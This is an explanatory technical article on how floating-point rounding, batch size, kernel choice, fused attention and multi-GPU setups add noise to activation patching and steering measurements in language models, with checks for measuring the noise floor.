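# Numerical precision and nondeterminism in activation patching and steering experiments

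## Patching, steering and floating-point numbers

Researchers use activation patching and steering to find out how a language model computes its answers. Both methods change the model's internal values, called activations, while it runs. In activation patching, a researcher replaces an activation with the value from a run on a different prompt. In steering, the researcher adds a chosen vector to the activations. The researcher then uses the size of the change in the model's output to measure how much the activation or vector matters.

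The computer rounds nearly every number in this calculation. The rounding depends on the number format, the program that the graphics processor (GPU) runs for each operation, and how many prompts it processes together. Two runs that should match can therefore differ slightly, which changes the measured effect. This hardly matters for large effects, but many experiments look for small ones. Little published work tests patching or steering directly against numerical noise, and most of the evidence comes from studies of activations and outputs without interventions.

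### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, its embedding. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms each position separately. Each part adds its output to the vector already at each position.

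This running vector is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, described it as the sum of the original embedding and the outputs of all previous layers:

residual stream after layer L = embedding + (attention 1 + MLP 1) + … + (attention L + MLP L)

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, gives the same equation and, for simplicity, leaves out the normalisation steps that rescale the vector. The vector has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. It has 768 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model that researchers often use for this kind of work. Each coordinate is the result of 24 successive additions to the embedding, two per layer, and the computer rounds after each one.

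The model converts the final vector into a raw score, or logit, for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities.

### Activation patching on one pair of prompts

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small works out who receives an object in a sentence with two names, and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads (the units that make up a layer's attention component). Nanda uses a version of their task in *Attribution Patching*, and it makes a convenient running example. The clean prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", and the right continuation is "Mary". The corrupted prompt changes the second "John" to "Mary", so the right continuation becomes "John".

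The measure is the logit difference, here the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". It is positive when "Mary" is more probable and negative when "John" is. A logit difference of d means the model gives "Mary" e^d times the probability of "John".

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, set out the procedure as three runs of the model:

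1. In the clean run, the model processes the clean prompt and the researcher saves its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, the model processes the corrupted prompt and the researcher records the output.
3. In the patched run, the model processes the corrupted prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with the saved one from the clean run.

If the patched run favours Mary, the overwritten activation carried enough information to turn the answer round. Zhang and Nanda put the result on a scale that usually runs from 0 (no better than the corrupted run) to 1 (clean behaviour fully restored):

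effect = (patched LD − corrupted LD) / (clean LD − corrupted LD)

where LD is the logit difference. The reverse experiment, with corrupted activations in a clean run, is also common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions answer different questions. Patching clean into corrupted tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, and patching corrupted into clean tests whether the behaviour needs it.

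Nanda patches the residual stream at every layer and token position. With 12 layers and a 14-token prompt, this takes 168 patched runs. In the early layers, the patch that matters is at the second name. The information moves around layers 7 and 8, and after that the patch that matters is at the final token. The tokens before the second name are the same in both prompts, and a token's activations in this kind of model depend only on that token and the ones before it, so patches at those positions should have no effect. Any effect comes from rounding or a bug.

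Zhang and Nanda recommend the logit difference over probability, partly because probability can miss components that push against the right answer. Nanda adds that the logit difference cancels the effect of anything in the model that raises both names' logits equally. On this task, *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) reports an average logit difference of 3.55 for GPT-2 small on clean input, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. With corrupted activations in all the attention heads, the average is −3.55. The scale from 0 to 1 therefore spans about 7.1 logits, and a component that restores 1% of the behaviour moves the logit difference by 0.07.

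### Steering

A steering vector is a vector that the researcher adds to a model's activations, scaled by a coefficient, to change the model's behaviour. If h is the residual stream at some layer, v the steering vector and α the coefficient, the rest of the network receives h + αv instead of h. The weights don't change. As *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, a common way to build v is to average the activations over each of two contrasting groups of examples and subtract one average from the other.

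*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), a study of divergent responses in language models, uses a fairly typical set-up. The vector v is the difference between two such averages, rescaled to length 1. During generation, the experimenters add αv to the residual stream at layer 40, at every token position, and the model always picks the highest-scoring next token (greedy decoding). A run with α = 0 serves as a control, since it should reproduce the unsteered behaviour.

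For the John and Mary prompts, subtracting the corrupted residual stream at the second name from the clean one gives a steering vector v. Adding αv to the corrupted run at that position changes nothing when α = 0, moves the residual stream halfway to its clean value when α = 0.5, and restores the clean value when α = 1. The logit difference measures the effect in every case. Patching inserts the same clean value, so in exact arithmetic it is the same experiment as steering with α = 1, but in floating-point arithmetic the two can differ.

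### Floating-point numbers

Computers store most non-integer numbers in floating-point form, which is scientific notation in base 2. A number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale, and a fraction that holds its digits:

value = ± 1.fraction × 2^exponent

The number 20, for instance, is 1.25 × 2^4. The exponent field limits how large a number can be, and the fraction field limits its precision. The gap between neighbouring representable numbers is called the spacing, or one unit in the last place (ULP). With p fraction bits, the spacing is 2^(e−p) for numbers between 2^e and 2^(e+1), so it doubles at each power of two.

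Three formats account for most work with language models:

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Spacing between 16 and 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fp32 | 8 | 23 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | about 0.0000019 |
| fp16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | about 0.0156 |
| bf16 | 8 | 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | 0.125 |

Both 16-bit formats use half the memory of fp32, but with different tradeoffs. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026), a study of how rounding changes activations, describes bf16 as sacrificing precision to keep the range of fp32. In bf16, the next number after 20 is 20.125, so a result of 20.05 rounds to 20. The spacing is at most 1/128 of the number itself, which gives between two and three significant decimal digits. *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (2026) also uses 1/128 as its approximation of the relative spacing for model weights.

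The spacing applies to the logits too. If a model outputs its logits in bf16 and the scores for "Mary" and "John" both lie between 16 and 32, their difference can only be a multiple of 0.125. On the 7.1-logit scale of the GPT-2 task, one step is 1.8% of the full effect, so the effect of a component that restores 1% of the behaviour is smaller than one step. This is a calculation from the number format, not a measurement of GPT-2 small. In fp32 the steps would be 65,536 times smaller.

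Rounding also breaks a rule of ordinary arithmetic. Addition is associative: (a + b) + c equals a + (b + c). Floating-point addition is not, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from an AI company, gives a two-line example:

(0.1 + 1e20) − 1e20 = 0

0.1 + (1e20 − 1e20) = 0.1

Here 1e20 means 10^20. Even in Python's default 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers of that size are 16,384 apart, so adding 0.1 leaves the large number unchanged and the subtraction then gives zero. In the second line, the large numbers cancel first and 0.1 remains. The same article describes a program that adds up eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The eight are four numbers between 10^−10 and 1 and their negatives, so their exact sum is zero. The program returns 102 different answers, all of them tiny.

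Rounding can make a patch and its algebraically equivalent steering vector produce different activations. Suppose that one coordinate of the residual stream is 24 in the corrupted run and 0.30 in the clean run, with everything in bf16. Patching copies the 0.30 across. Steering first computes the difference, 0.30 − 24 = −23.70, which bf16 rounds to −23.75. Adding this to 24 gives 0.25, which is about a sixth below the intended value. The example uses values of very different sizes to make the error large.

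In a language model, the order of addition matters mostly in long sums. Each entry of a matrix product is computed by a reduction, an operation that combines many numbers into one, and the sum often has thousands of terms. The kernel, the GPU program that carries out the operation, determines how the sum is split and in what order the parts are combined.

### Accuracy, determinism and batch invariance

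People often use "reproducible" or "precise" for three different properties. Accuracy is closeness to the result of exact arithmetic. Run-to-run determinism means that the same input in the same batch on the same machine gives identical bits every time. Batch invariance means that a prompt's result does not depend on the number or content of the other prompts in its batch.

A computation can be accurate, repeatable or batch-invariant without having the other two properties. An fp32 sum can be accurate to within a few units in the last place while its final bits vary with the timing of the GPU's cores and the batch size. A bf16 kernel can return the same bits on every run at one batch size and different bits at another, and be inaccurate at both. A low-precision kernel could divide its sums in the same way at every batch size but combine the parts in whatever order the cores finish, so its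 results would be unaffected by the batch but neither accurate nor repeatable. This last case is rather artificial, because a kernel written for batch invariance normally fixes the order of addition, which makes it deterministic as well.

Determinism without batch invariance is the usual case, and the easiest to misinterpret. Thinking Machines demonstrates it with two short tests. In the first, a GPU multiplies the same two 2,048 × 2,048 bf16 matrices a thousand times, and the results are bitwise identical. In the second, it multiplies one row of a matrix by another matrix, then multiplies the full matrix and takes the same row of the result. The two rows should be mathematically equal, but they differ by as much as 1,669.25. The gap is this large because the inputs range from −1,000 to 1,000, so the sums contain products of up to a million that mostly cancel. It does not indicate the size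 of errors in a real model.

*Factorized Context Attention* (2026), a paper on answering questions about very long documents and videos, reports more realistic measurements from the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B with logits in bf16. Repeating a batch of eight sequences reproduced the answer scores exactly on all 11 questions tested. Running the sequences in batches of eight instead of one at a time changed the scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75 over 225 questions. The experiment involved no patching or steering, and the documents were whole novels, so the numbers do not carry over directly to a 14-token prompt. Still, a change of 0.25 would be 3.5% of the John and Mary scale, which is more than the effect of many single components that a researcher might want to rank.

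A rerun that matches to the last bit is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. Khatri ran every model in PyTorch's deterministic mode, and notes that this mode suppresses variation at a fixed batch shape but does not make the kernels batch-invariant. Greedy decoding does not remove the variation between batch shapes either. *From Behavior to Mechanism* states that with greedy decoding, any difference between outputs comes from α alone. This is true only if the steered and unsteered runs also use the same batch shape and the same kernels. If a researcher runs the clean prompt by itself and the patched prompts sixteen at a time, the runs differ in batch size as well as in the activation.

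Rounding can account for most of a measured quantity. *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026), a study of merged models, computed a quantity from differences between activations in bf16 and then recomputed it from the same starting state in fp32. It shrank to 14–23% of its former size, and the paper attributes 75–90% of the original value to rounding. Comparisons between two conditions were affected less, because the rounding error was much the same in both and cancelled. A patching effect is also a comparison between two runs, but the intervention changes the numbers that later layers round, so the error cancels only to the extent that it is the same in both runs. For any patching or steering result, it therefore matters whether the measured effect is larger than rounding alone would produce.

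## Why the same prompt gives different activations

A forward pass is one run of a prompt through the model, from the embeddings to the logits. In each of its 12 layers, GPT-2 small takes the same steps:

1. It normalises the residual stream, which rescales each token's vector to a standard size.
2. It multiplies the result by weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value vector for each attention head.
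3. Each head compares a token's query with the keys of that token and the earlier ones, and averages their values with weights that depend on the match.
4. The model multiplies the averages by another weight matrix and adds the result to the residual stream.
5. It normalises again, runs the MLP (two matrix multiplications with a nonlinear function between them) and adds that result too.

A last normalisation and a last matrix multiplication produce the logits.

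Rounding occurs during the arithmetic and again when a kernel writes its result to memory. GPUs usually keep the running total of a long sum in fp32 even if the inputs are in bf16, so the rounding errors inside the sum are small. Writing the result to memory in bf16 then discards 16 of the 23 fraction bits. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) describes a program that imitates the GPU's arithmetic on an ordinary processor. To match Qwen3-4B bit for bit, the program had to round to bf16 after every projection (multiplication by a weight matrix) and at most of the other boundaries between kernels.

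The variation comes from the reductions in matrix multiplication, normalisation and attention. Element-wise operations, such as adding two vectors or taking exponentials, handle each number separately, and in PyTorch their results don't depend on the batch size. The GPU's circuits for exponentials and square roots are approximate, and Cankaya measured errors of up to two units in the last place, but the same input always gave the same output.

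### A sum of four numbers

Suppose a kernel adds 256, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.75 in bf16. Between 256 and 512 the spacing is 2, so every intermediate result in that range rounds to an even number. Adding the numbers one after another gives:

256 + 0.75 = 256.75 → 256

256 + 0.75 = 256.75 → 256

256 + 0.75 = 256.75 → 256

Adding them in pairs gives:

256 + 0.75 = 256.75 → 256

0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5

256 + 1.5 = 257.5 → 258

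The exact sum is 258.25. The first order loses all three small numbers, and the second loses only one of them before the final rounding.

With an fp32 running total, both orders would give exactly 258.25. Sums of thousands of numbers whose running totals need rounding in fp32 still depend on the order, but the differences are far smaller. The final totals usually round to the same bf16 number, except when they fall on either side of a midpoint between adjacent bf16 numbers. For example, 20.062498 rounds to 20 and 20.062502 rounds to 20.125. These totals are two fp32 spacings apart, but the rounded results are about 30,000 times as far apart.

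Suppose two orders of addition give totals ten fp32 spacings apart. A rounding midpoint would lie between the totals in about one of every 6,500 entries, and those entries would round differently. For a 14-token prompt, each component of GPT-2 small adds 14 × 768 = 10,752 entries to the residual stream, so one or two of them would change in the first layer. The next layer's sums include the changed entries, so its totals differ by larger amounts and round differently more often. A few layers later, the difference has spread through most of the vector.

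### Matrix multiplication

In GPT-2 small, most entries of a matrix product are sums of 768 products, and those for the MLP's second matrix are sums of 3,072.

The hardware fixes the order of addition at the lowest level. Tensor cores, the GPU circuits for matrix multiplication, add several products at once. According to Cankaya, one step on NVIDIA's A100 adds eight bf16 products to the running total, and one instruction chains two such steps, so a 768-term sum takes 48 instructions. Each step aligns the products with the largest one and cuts off the bits outside a fixed window. These details vary between GPU generations, and *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) lists them as a reason two types of GPU return different bits. Cankaya got identical results on different cards of the same model.

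Software determines the order above that level. A kernel divides the output matrix into rectangular tiles and assigns each tile to one of the GPU's cores. The rows of the output are the tokens in the batch, and the columns are the output features. If there are plenty of tiles, each core can work through all the terms of its own sums. With few tiles, many cores would have nothing to do. Thinking Machines give the example of a 1,024 × 1,024 output with tiles of 128 × 128. That makes 64 tiles, which is too few to occupy a large GPU. (An H100 has 132 cores in its most common version.)

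The usual remedy is to divide each sum between cores, a technique called split-K because K denotes the summed dimension. Two cores each add half the terms, and a further step adds the two partial sums. This changes the order of addition in the same way as moving from the first order to the second in the four-number example.

Batch size matters because it sets the number of rows. One 14-token prompt has 14 rows, so a 768-column output needs only 6 tiles of 128 × 128. Sixteen such prompts need 12 tiles, and all 168 patched runs in a single batch would need 114. Splitting the sums therefore makes sense for the single prompt but not for the batch of 168. At small sizes, a library may also switch to a different tensor-core instruction or to a kernel that doesn't use tensor cores. According to *CoRun* (2026), a paper on deterministic inference, kernels don't use the same summation order for every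 batch size because always splitting creates unnecessary work for large batches, and never splitting leaves the GPU underused for a single prompt.

PyTorch normally gets its matrix kernels from cuBLAS, an NVIDIA library that chooses among many kernels based on matrix shape and GPU type. Cankaya found no obvious pattern in the selection and had to catalogue it shape by shape.

He also kept the first prompt fixed and varied the others in the batch. Adding prompts generally changed the first prompt's results, but changing the text of the added prompts never did. The effect of batch size weakened as prompts grew longer. When the model read the prompts in one pass, batch size no longer affected the first prompt's results above roughly 4,000 tokens, probably because the matrices were large enough that the library used the same kernels regardless of batch size. Prompts in patching experiments are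 often a few dozen tokens long, so they fall in the range where batch size matters most.

A prompt's position in the batch normally makes no difference to its activations. *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) lists cuBLAS multiplication as affected by batch size but not by position. Thinking Machines mention one exception, the stream-K strategy, which divides the sums differently for different tiles.

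These details affect ordinary experiments. If a researcher runs the 168 patches in batches of 16, the last batch has only eight. Those eight patches run with different matrix shapes from the rest, so their rounding may differ slightly. Padding, the filler tokens that bring prompts to equal length, also changes the shapes. In the forum thread *Why do the value of logits change*, nnethercott padded two sentences to one token more than the longer of them, and both sets of logits from the small model DistilBERT failed a closeness check against unpadded runs. Without the extra token, the longer sentence passed. Another user in the thread saw the logits of Llama-3-8B change when the batch contained the same prompt twice. The difference disappeared in fp32, but part of the model then ran on the CPU, so the number format was not the only change.

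### Normalisation layers

Many recent models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates:

output_i = w_i × x_i / √(mean of x² + ε)

Here w_i is a learned weight and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. GPT-2 uses the older LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean. Both methods reduce over the coordinates of one token's vector.

The simplest kernel assigns each token to one core, so the order of addition is the same at every batch size. When there are fewer tokens than cores, a kernel can run faster by splitting one token's sum across several cores, but this changes the order of addition. Gond and colleagues list the default RMSNorm kernels of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models, as dependent on batch size.

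Summing the squares in RMSNorm takes far less computation than a matrix multiplication, but the result affects every coordinate. If the mean of squares changes by one part in a million, every coordinate changes by about half a part in a million before rounding to bf16, and any coordinate near the midpoint between two bf16 values can round to the other one.

### Fused attention

For one query, let s_j be its score with key j and v_j the value vector at that position. Attention computes:

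output = Σ e^(s_j) v_j / Σ e^(s_j)

Programs first subtract the largest score from every score, which keeps the exponentials from overflowing and leaves the ratio unchanged. The traditional implementation uses one kernel to compute and store all the scores, another to turn them into weights, and a third to form the weighted average.

Fused attention does everything in one kernel and never stores the full table of scores. Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, describe the procedure in FlashAttention-2, a standard fused kernel. It handles the keys in blocks and keeps three running quantities for each query: the maximum score so far m, the sum of exponentials ℓ, and an output o that it has not yet divided by the sum. For each new block:

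1. It computes the block's scores and updates the maximum from m to m′.
2. It multiplies the old ℓ and the old o by e^(m − m′), so that they refer to the new maximum.
3. It adds the block's exponentials e^(s_j − m′) to ℓ, and the same exponentials times their values v_j to o.

After the last block, the output is o/ℓ.

Suppose the first block has scores 2 and 1, and the second has 4 and 0. After the first block, the running maximum m is 2 and the running sum ℓ is 1 + e^(−1) = 1.368. The second block raises the maximum to 4, so the fused kernel multiplies 1.368 by e^(−2) and adds 1 + e^(−4), which gives 1.203. Subtracting 4 from every score at the start and then summing the exponentials gives the same number in exact arithmetic. On a GPU the last bits can differ, because the fused kernel multiplies two rounded exponentials where the direct method computes one.

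The fused kernel also adds the softmax terms block by block, divides by their sum after averaging the values instead of before, and keeps scores in fp32 that separate kernels might store in 16 bits. The 14-token John and Mary prompts usually fit in one block and need no rescaling, so only the score precision and the late division are likely to matter for them.

Researchers have measured whether this makes fused attention less accurate, with conflicting results. In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) compared fused and standard attention with a 64-bit calculation on random inputs. In bf16, the largest error of fused attention was about ten times that of standard attention. It grew with sequence length and shrank with larger blocks, as expected if the rescaling is responsible. However, they measured their own re-implementation of the algorithm, which they had validated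 against the real kernel. *FlashAttention-3* (2024), which introduced the next version of the kernel, reports that fused attention was more accurate in fp16. On random inputs with a few large outliers, the root-mean-square error was 0.00019 for the fused kernels and 0.00032 for the standard implementation. The paper attributes the lower error to keeping intermediate results in fp32.

The two studies used different formats, inputs and error measures, so they don't directly contradict each other. Qiu and Yao's experiments are evidence that dividing the sequence into blocks didn't cause at least one well-known failure. They studied a GPT-2 model the size of GPT-2 small whose training collapsed with fused attention in bf16. The collapse still occurred when they put the whole sequence into one block, and computing the attention output in fp32 prevented it. The bf16 errors in that output tended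 to go in one direction and accumulated over training steps. This accumulation doesn't occur in a single forward pass. For patching, the safer conclusion is that fused and separate-step attention give different numbers, so a researcher who uses one for the baseline and the other for the patched run adds that difference to the effect.

Batch size has little influence on FlashAttention-2 when the model reads a whole prompt, because one core goes through all the keys for a given query. During generation, each sequence has only one new query, which would leave most cores idle, so kernels split the keys into parts and divide them among several cores. Each core computes its own m, ℓ and o, and a final step rescales and combines them. The number of parts can depend on how many sequences the GPU is processing, and the order of addition changes with it. This affects steering experiments, which often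 generate text, more than patching on fixed prompts.

Stored keys and values can also shift the block boundaries. In an example from Thinking Machines, a kernel with blocks of 32 has 80 stored keys and 48 new ones. It uses five blocks if it processes the two groups separately, three for the stored keys and two for the new ones, but four if it processes all 128 keys together. The same text can therefore give different activations depending on whether the model processes the whole prompt at once or continues from a saved prefix.

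### Concurrency or batch size

A common explanation for varying outputs is that thousands of GPU threads run at once, finish in an unpredictable order, and add their results in that order. This does happen with an atomic add, which lets many cores add to the same memory location. The hardware guarantees that every contribution is included, but not the order in which they are added. If 100 cores each add one number to a shared total, the order can differ between two identical runs, and the total can round differently as a result.

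In September 2025, Horace He of Thinking Machines argued that users of online language models get varying answers because the number of other users changes the batch size, which changes the order of addition. He ruled out atomic adds as the cause. A typical forward pass, he wrote, contains none, because there are usually enough rows or tiles for each core to complete its own sums. When a kernel does split a sum, it can combine the parts in a fixed order with little loss of speed. The forward pass therefore returns the same bits for the same batch.

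Later work mostly supports this explanation. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) adopts it, and *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a paper on automatically written GPU kernels, calls floating-point atomics uncommon in current forward passes. The explanation also fits NVIDIA's documentation, which states that the default reduction in CUB, its library of basic GPU operations, uses a fixed tree instead of atomics. In the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*, a user quotes an older description of cuBLAS that guarantees identical bits on every run for the same library version, GPU architecture and number of cores.

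Cankaya provides the most direct evidence. Repeated runs were identical to the last bit, without any determinism settings, when the GPU model, software, weights, number of GPUs and batch size were fixed. His program imitating the arithmetic also matched all 71 million intermediate values of an attention block bit for bit at a length of 4,000 tokens, which would be unlikely if the order of addition were random.

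He did find exceptions, all in quantised models, which store their weights as small integers to save memory. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model in one such format gave identical results with one kernel and varying results with another, whose code contains atomic adds. He's claim that the forward pass involves no atomic operations is therefore slightly too strong, but it holds for the unquantised models that most patching studies use.

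Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) write in *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* that the order in which split-K kernels combine partial sums varies with thread scheduling. This is true of split-K kernels that use atomics, but a kernel can also combine the sums in a fixed order, and Cankaya's repeated runs suggest that the common split-K kernels do.

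When a researcher has a GPU to herself, nobody else's requests affect the result, and any variation in batch size comes from her own code.

### Where the order is still random

Atomic adds remain common in backward passes, which compute gradients. Thinking Machines name FlashAttention's backward pass as the main case in language models. Cankaya found atomic adds in some versions of FlashAttention-3's backward code and also mentions backward kernels for normalisation layers. Ordinary patching and steering need no gradients once the steering vector exists, but attribution patching uses them to estimate the effects of many patches at once. Its estimates can therefore vary between identical runs even at a fixed batch size.

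The other main group is scatter-type operations, such as PyTorch's scatter_add, which add values to positions given by a list of indices. If a batch contains the token "John" many times, the gradient for its embedding is a sum with one contribution from each occurrence, and atomic adds may add these in any order. The order can change the result when there are three or more contributions, but not when two are added to a total of zero, because a + b equals b + a even in floating-point arithmetic. Code that adds a steering vector at a list of token positions is also a scatter-type operation, but its result is deterministic if each position appears only once, because each position then receives only one addition.

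### Compiled code and several GPUs

PyTorch can run a model one operation at a time ("eager" mode) or compile it first, which merges several operations into one kernel. The PyTorch developer Edward Yang wrote in 2024 that the compiler "does not guarantee exact bitwise equivalence with eager code", according to GitCode's *Explanation of Automatic Fusion Module Precision Consistency*. The compiler may choose a different algorithm for a matrix multiplication, or skip rounding to 16 bits between merged operations. Skipping the rounding usually makes the result more accurate, but it still differs from the eager result. One user reports in *Torch.compile _softmax in MultiheadAttention does not return same value as eager* that a compiled softmax differed from the eager one even with PyTorch's determinism settings on.

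Patching code has to read or replace activations in the middle of the model, so an activation that a compiled baseline would have kept in fp32 inside a merged kernel may instead be written to memory in bf16. A compiled baseline and an eager patched run could therefore differ even if the patch changed nothing. PyTorch also doesn't guarantee bitwise-identical results across releases or between CPU and GPU.

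Models too large for one GPU add another reduction. In tensor parallelism, several GPUs share each weight matrix. Zhang and colleagues distinguish two ways of dividing it. If each GPU takes some of the output columns, every sum stays whole. If each takes some of the rows, it computes only part of every sum, and the GPUs must add their parts:

XW = X₁W₁ + X₂W₂ + … + X_C W_C

where C is the number of GPUs. Transformers commonly use the second kind for the last matrix of each attention part and each MLP, just before the result enters the residual stream. Changing C therefore changes the order of addition at every layer. On competition mathematics problems, the same prompts gave different outputs with one, two, four and eight GPUs. Dividing by columns avoids this particular problem, but each GPU then multiplies a narrower matrix, and the library may select a different kernel for the new shape.

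The method of adding the parts also matters. According to Gond and colleagues, the classic ring method, in which GPUs pass partial sums around a circle, adds them in an order that depends on a token's position in the batch. Zhang and colleagues say such operations are often nondeterministic. But Cankaya got bitwise identical results from repeated runs of several models under tensor parallelism, so the order can stay the same when nothing in the set-up changes.

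Pipeline parallelism places whole layers on different GPUs and passes the activations from one GPU to the next. It doesn't split any sums across GPUs, and Cankaya got identical outputs when running a Mistral model this way on one, two and four GPUs.

### Mixture-of-experts models

In the models discussed so far, a small rounding difference starts by changing the activations only slightly. In mixture-of-experts models, it can cause a large change within a single layer. These models replace each MLP with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router scores the experts for each token. Only the K highest-scoring experts run, and the layer's output is a weighted average of their outputs.

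If two experts are nearly tied for the last place, a rounding difference in their scores can decide which of them runs. The output then changes by about

g × (E_a(x) − E_b(x))

where E_a and E_b are the outputs of the two experts and g is the weight that either would receive. This jump does not shrink as the rounding error shrinks. Higher precision makes such switches rarer, but each one is as large as before.

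Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, measured how often routing decisions differ when the same text runs through two programs, SGLang and the training system Megatron. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and its answers to 2,048 mathematics problems. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens went to a different expert in at least one layer. The output probabilities also differed more between the two programs for this model than for Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. The KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, was 0.0015 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 0.00064 for Qwen3-8B.

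They then recorded the expert choices in one program and imposed them in the other, which is close to activation patching applied to the router. The divergence fell to 0.00075, so the expert switches account for most of the extra difference. Two separate programs differ in many kernels at once, so changing the batch size within one program would probably switch fewer experts.

The *Special Cases* page in the documentation for TransformerLens, a library for patching and similar experiments, warns of the same amplification. For the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral in half precision, the library's developers found that the absolute error of the logits, relative to the original implementation, had a standard deviation of about 0.002. That is small next to the 7.1-logit scale of the GPT-2 task, but an average over many logits can be small even when a few tokens have much larger errors. Ma and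 colleagues found that pattern in their comparison, where tokens whose probability differed by more than a factor of two between the programs were about ten times as common in the mixture-of-experts model as in the other model.

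## Measuring the noise before measuring an effect

The noise floor of a patching or steering experiment is the amount by which the measured effect changes when a researcher changes only things that should not matter, such as the batch size. It depends on the model, the number format, the GPU and the length of the prompts, so a value from someone else's experiment is only a rough guide. Four checks, in this order, measure it:

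| Check | What changes | Where a difference comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the identical run | Nothing | Random order of addition, or a new choice of kernels |
| Apply a null intervention | The patching code is active | Side effects of that code |
| Change the batch size and the other prompts in the batch | Matrix shapes | Rounding that depends on the batch |
| Rerun some of the prompts in fp32 | Number format | All the rounding error of the 16-bit format |

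The order of the checks matters because an unexplained difference in an early check also affects the later ones. For example, if two identical runs disagree, a researcher can't attribute a difference between runs with different batch sizes to the batch size.

To measure the noise in the effect for the John and Mary prompts, the researcher computes the effect (patched logit difference minus corrupted logit difference) at two batch sizes and subtracts one result from the other. Comparing only the logits of unpatched runs usually overestimates the noise floor, because part of the rounding error is the same in the patched and corrupted runs and cancels in the effect.

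### Repeating the run

The researcher runs the same batch twice and compares the logits bit for bit. For an ordinary forward pass, they are normally identical. If they differ, some operation is adding numbers in an order that changes between runs.

Repeating the run in a newly started program is also worthwhile, because some inference programs time several kernels at startup and keep the fastest, so two launches can use different kernels. *How Far Does Second-Order Linear Response Predict Quantization Mismatch?* (2026) measured the effect for Qwen3-8B in bf16 on 256 texts of 768 tokens. Reruns with the same kernels were bitwise identical. Runs with different kernels, or with the model split across two or four GPUs, differed by a KL divergence of 0.17–0.22 nats per text (roughly 0.0002–0.0003 nats per token).

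In the same experiment, batch size hardly mattered once the kernels were fixed. Between batches of 8 and 256 texts, 99.3% of the token log-probabilities agreed. This is compatible with the evidence that batch size is the main source of variation, because eight texts of 768 tokens already give the matrices 6,144 rows. Cankaya found that batch size stopped mattering at about that scale, which short patching prompts rarely reach.

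### Null interventions

A null intervention should change nothing. The researcher patches an activation with its own saved value, or adds a steering vector with a coefficient of zero. If the kernels and batch shape are the same as in the run without the intervention, the later layers receive exactly the same numbers and the logits should match to the last bit. Any difference comes from the patching code, often for one of these reasons:

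- The code saved the activations one prompt at a time and inserts them into a batch of 16, so the saved values carry the rounding of a different batch shape.
- To save memory, the code stores fp32 activations in bf16.
- The steering vector is in fp32 and the activations are in bf16. PyTorch returns the sum in fp32, and unless the code converts it back, later operations may run in a different format.
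- The baseline runs as compiled code and the patched run does not.

A zero-coefficient run can catch these problems only if the steering code executes. A script that skips the addition when α = 0 compares the model with itself and passes automatically.

In Nanda's experiment on the John and Mary prompts, 108 of the 168 patches are already null interventions. These are the patches at the nine positions before the second name. They also test the code that saves activations, because the values they insert come from the clean run.

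A null patch can show zero effect either because the setup adds no noise or because the patching code never ran. The researcher can distinguish these cases with a patch whose result is known. If they overwrite the residual stream at every token position after some layer with its clean values, the rest of the network must produce the clean logits exactly.

Even a correct zero doesn't measure the rounding noise, because the two runs made the same rounding errors. With a real patch, the errors no longer match completely.

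### Changing the batch

A researcher can measure the rounding noise by repeating the corrupted and patched runs at several batch sizes and with different neighbours in the batch. Fu, Martínez and colleagues describe an easily copied procedure in *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026). They placed one test question in a batch of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and filled the rest with random questions from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions. They did this 50 times per batch size for each of ten test questions, on four models and four types of GPU, all in bf16. For each generated token, they computed the standard deviation and range of the probabilities across runs, stopping where the texts diverged.

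The probabilities varied mostly when they were between 0.2 and 0.8, and barely at all near 0 or 1. The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere. Softmax explains this: a small change δ in a token's logit changes its probability p by about

p(1 − p) × δ

A change of 0.08 logits moves a probability of 0.5 by 0.02, but a probability of 0.99 by only 0.0008. Probabilities measured on confident prompts will look very stable, but the effects shrink by the same factor as the noise, which doesn't happen with the logit difference.

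The variation grew with batch size and was similar across GPU types and across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. Fu and colleagues attribute it to the order in which the GPU processes concurrent prompts, but their random neighbours also differed in length, which alone changes the matrix shapes. Cankaya found that the text of the neighbours makes no difference, which favours the explanation based on length. The noise measurement for a patching experiment should therefore use neighbours of varying length if the real runs do.

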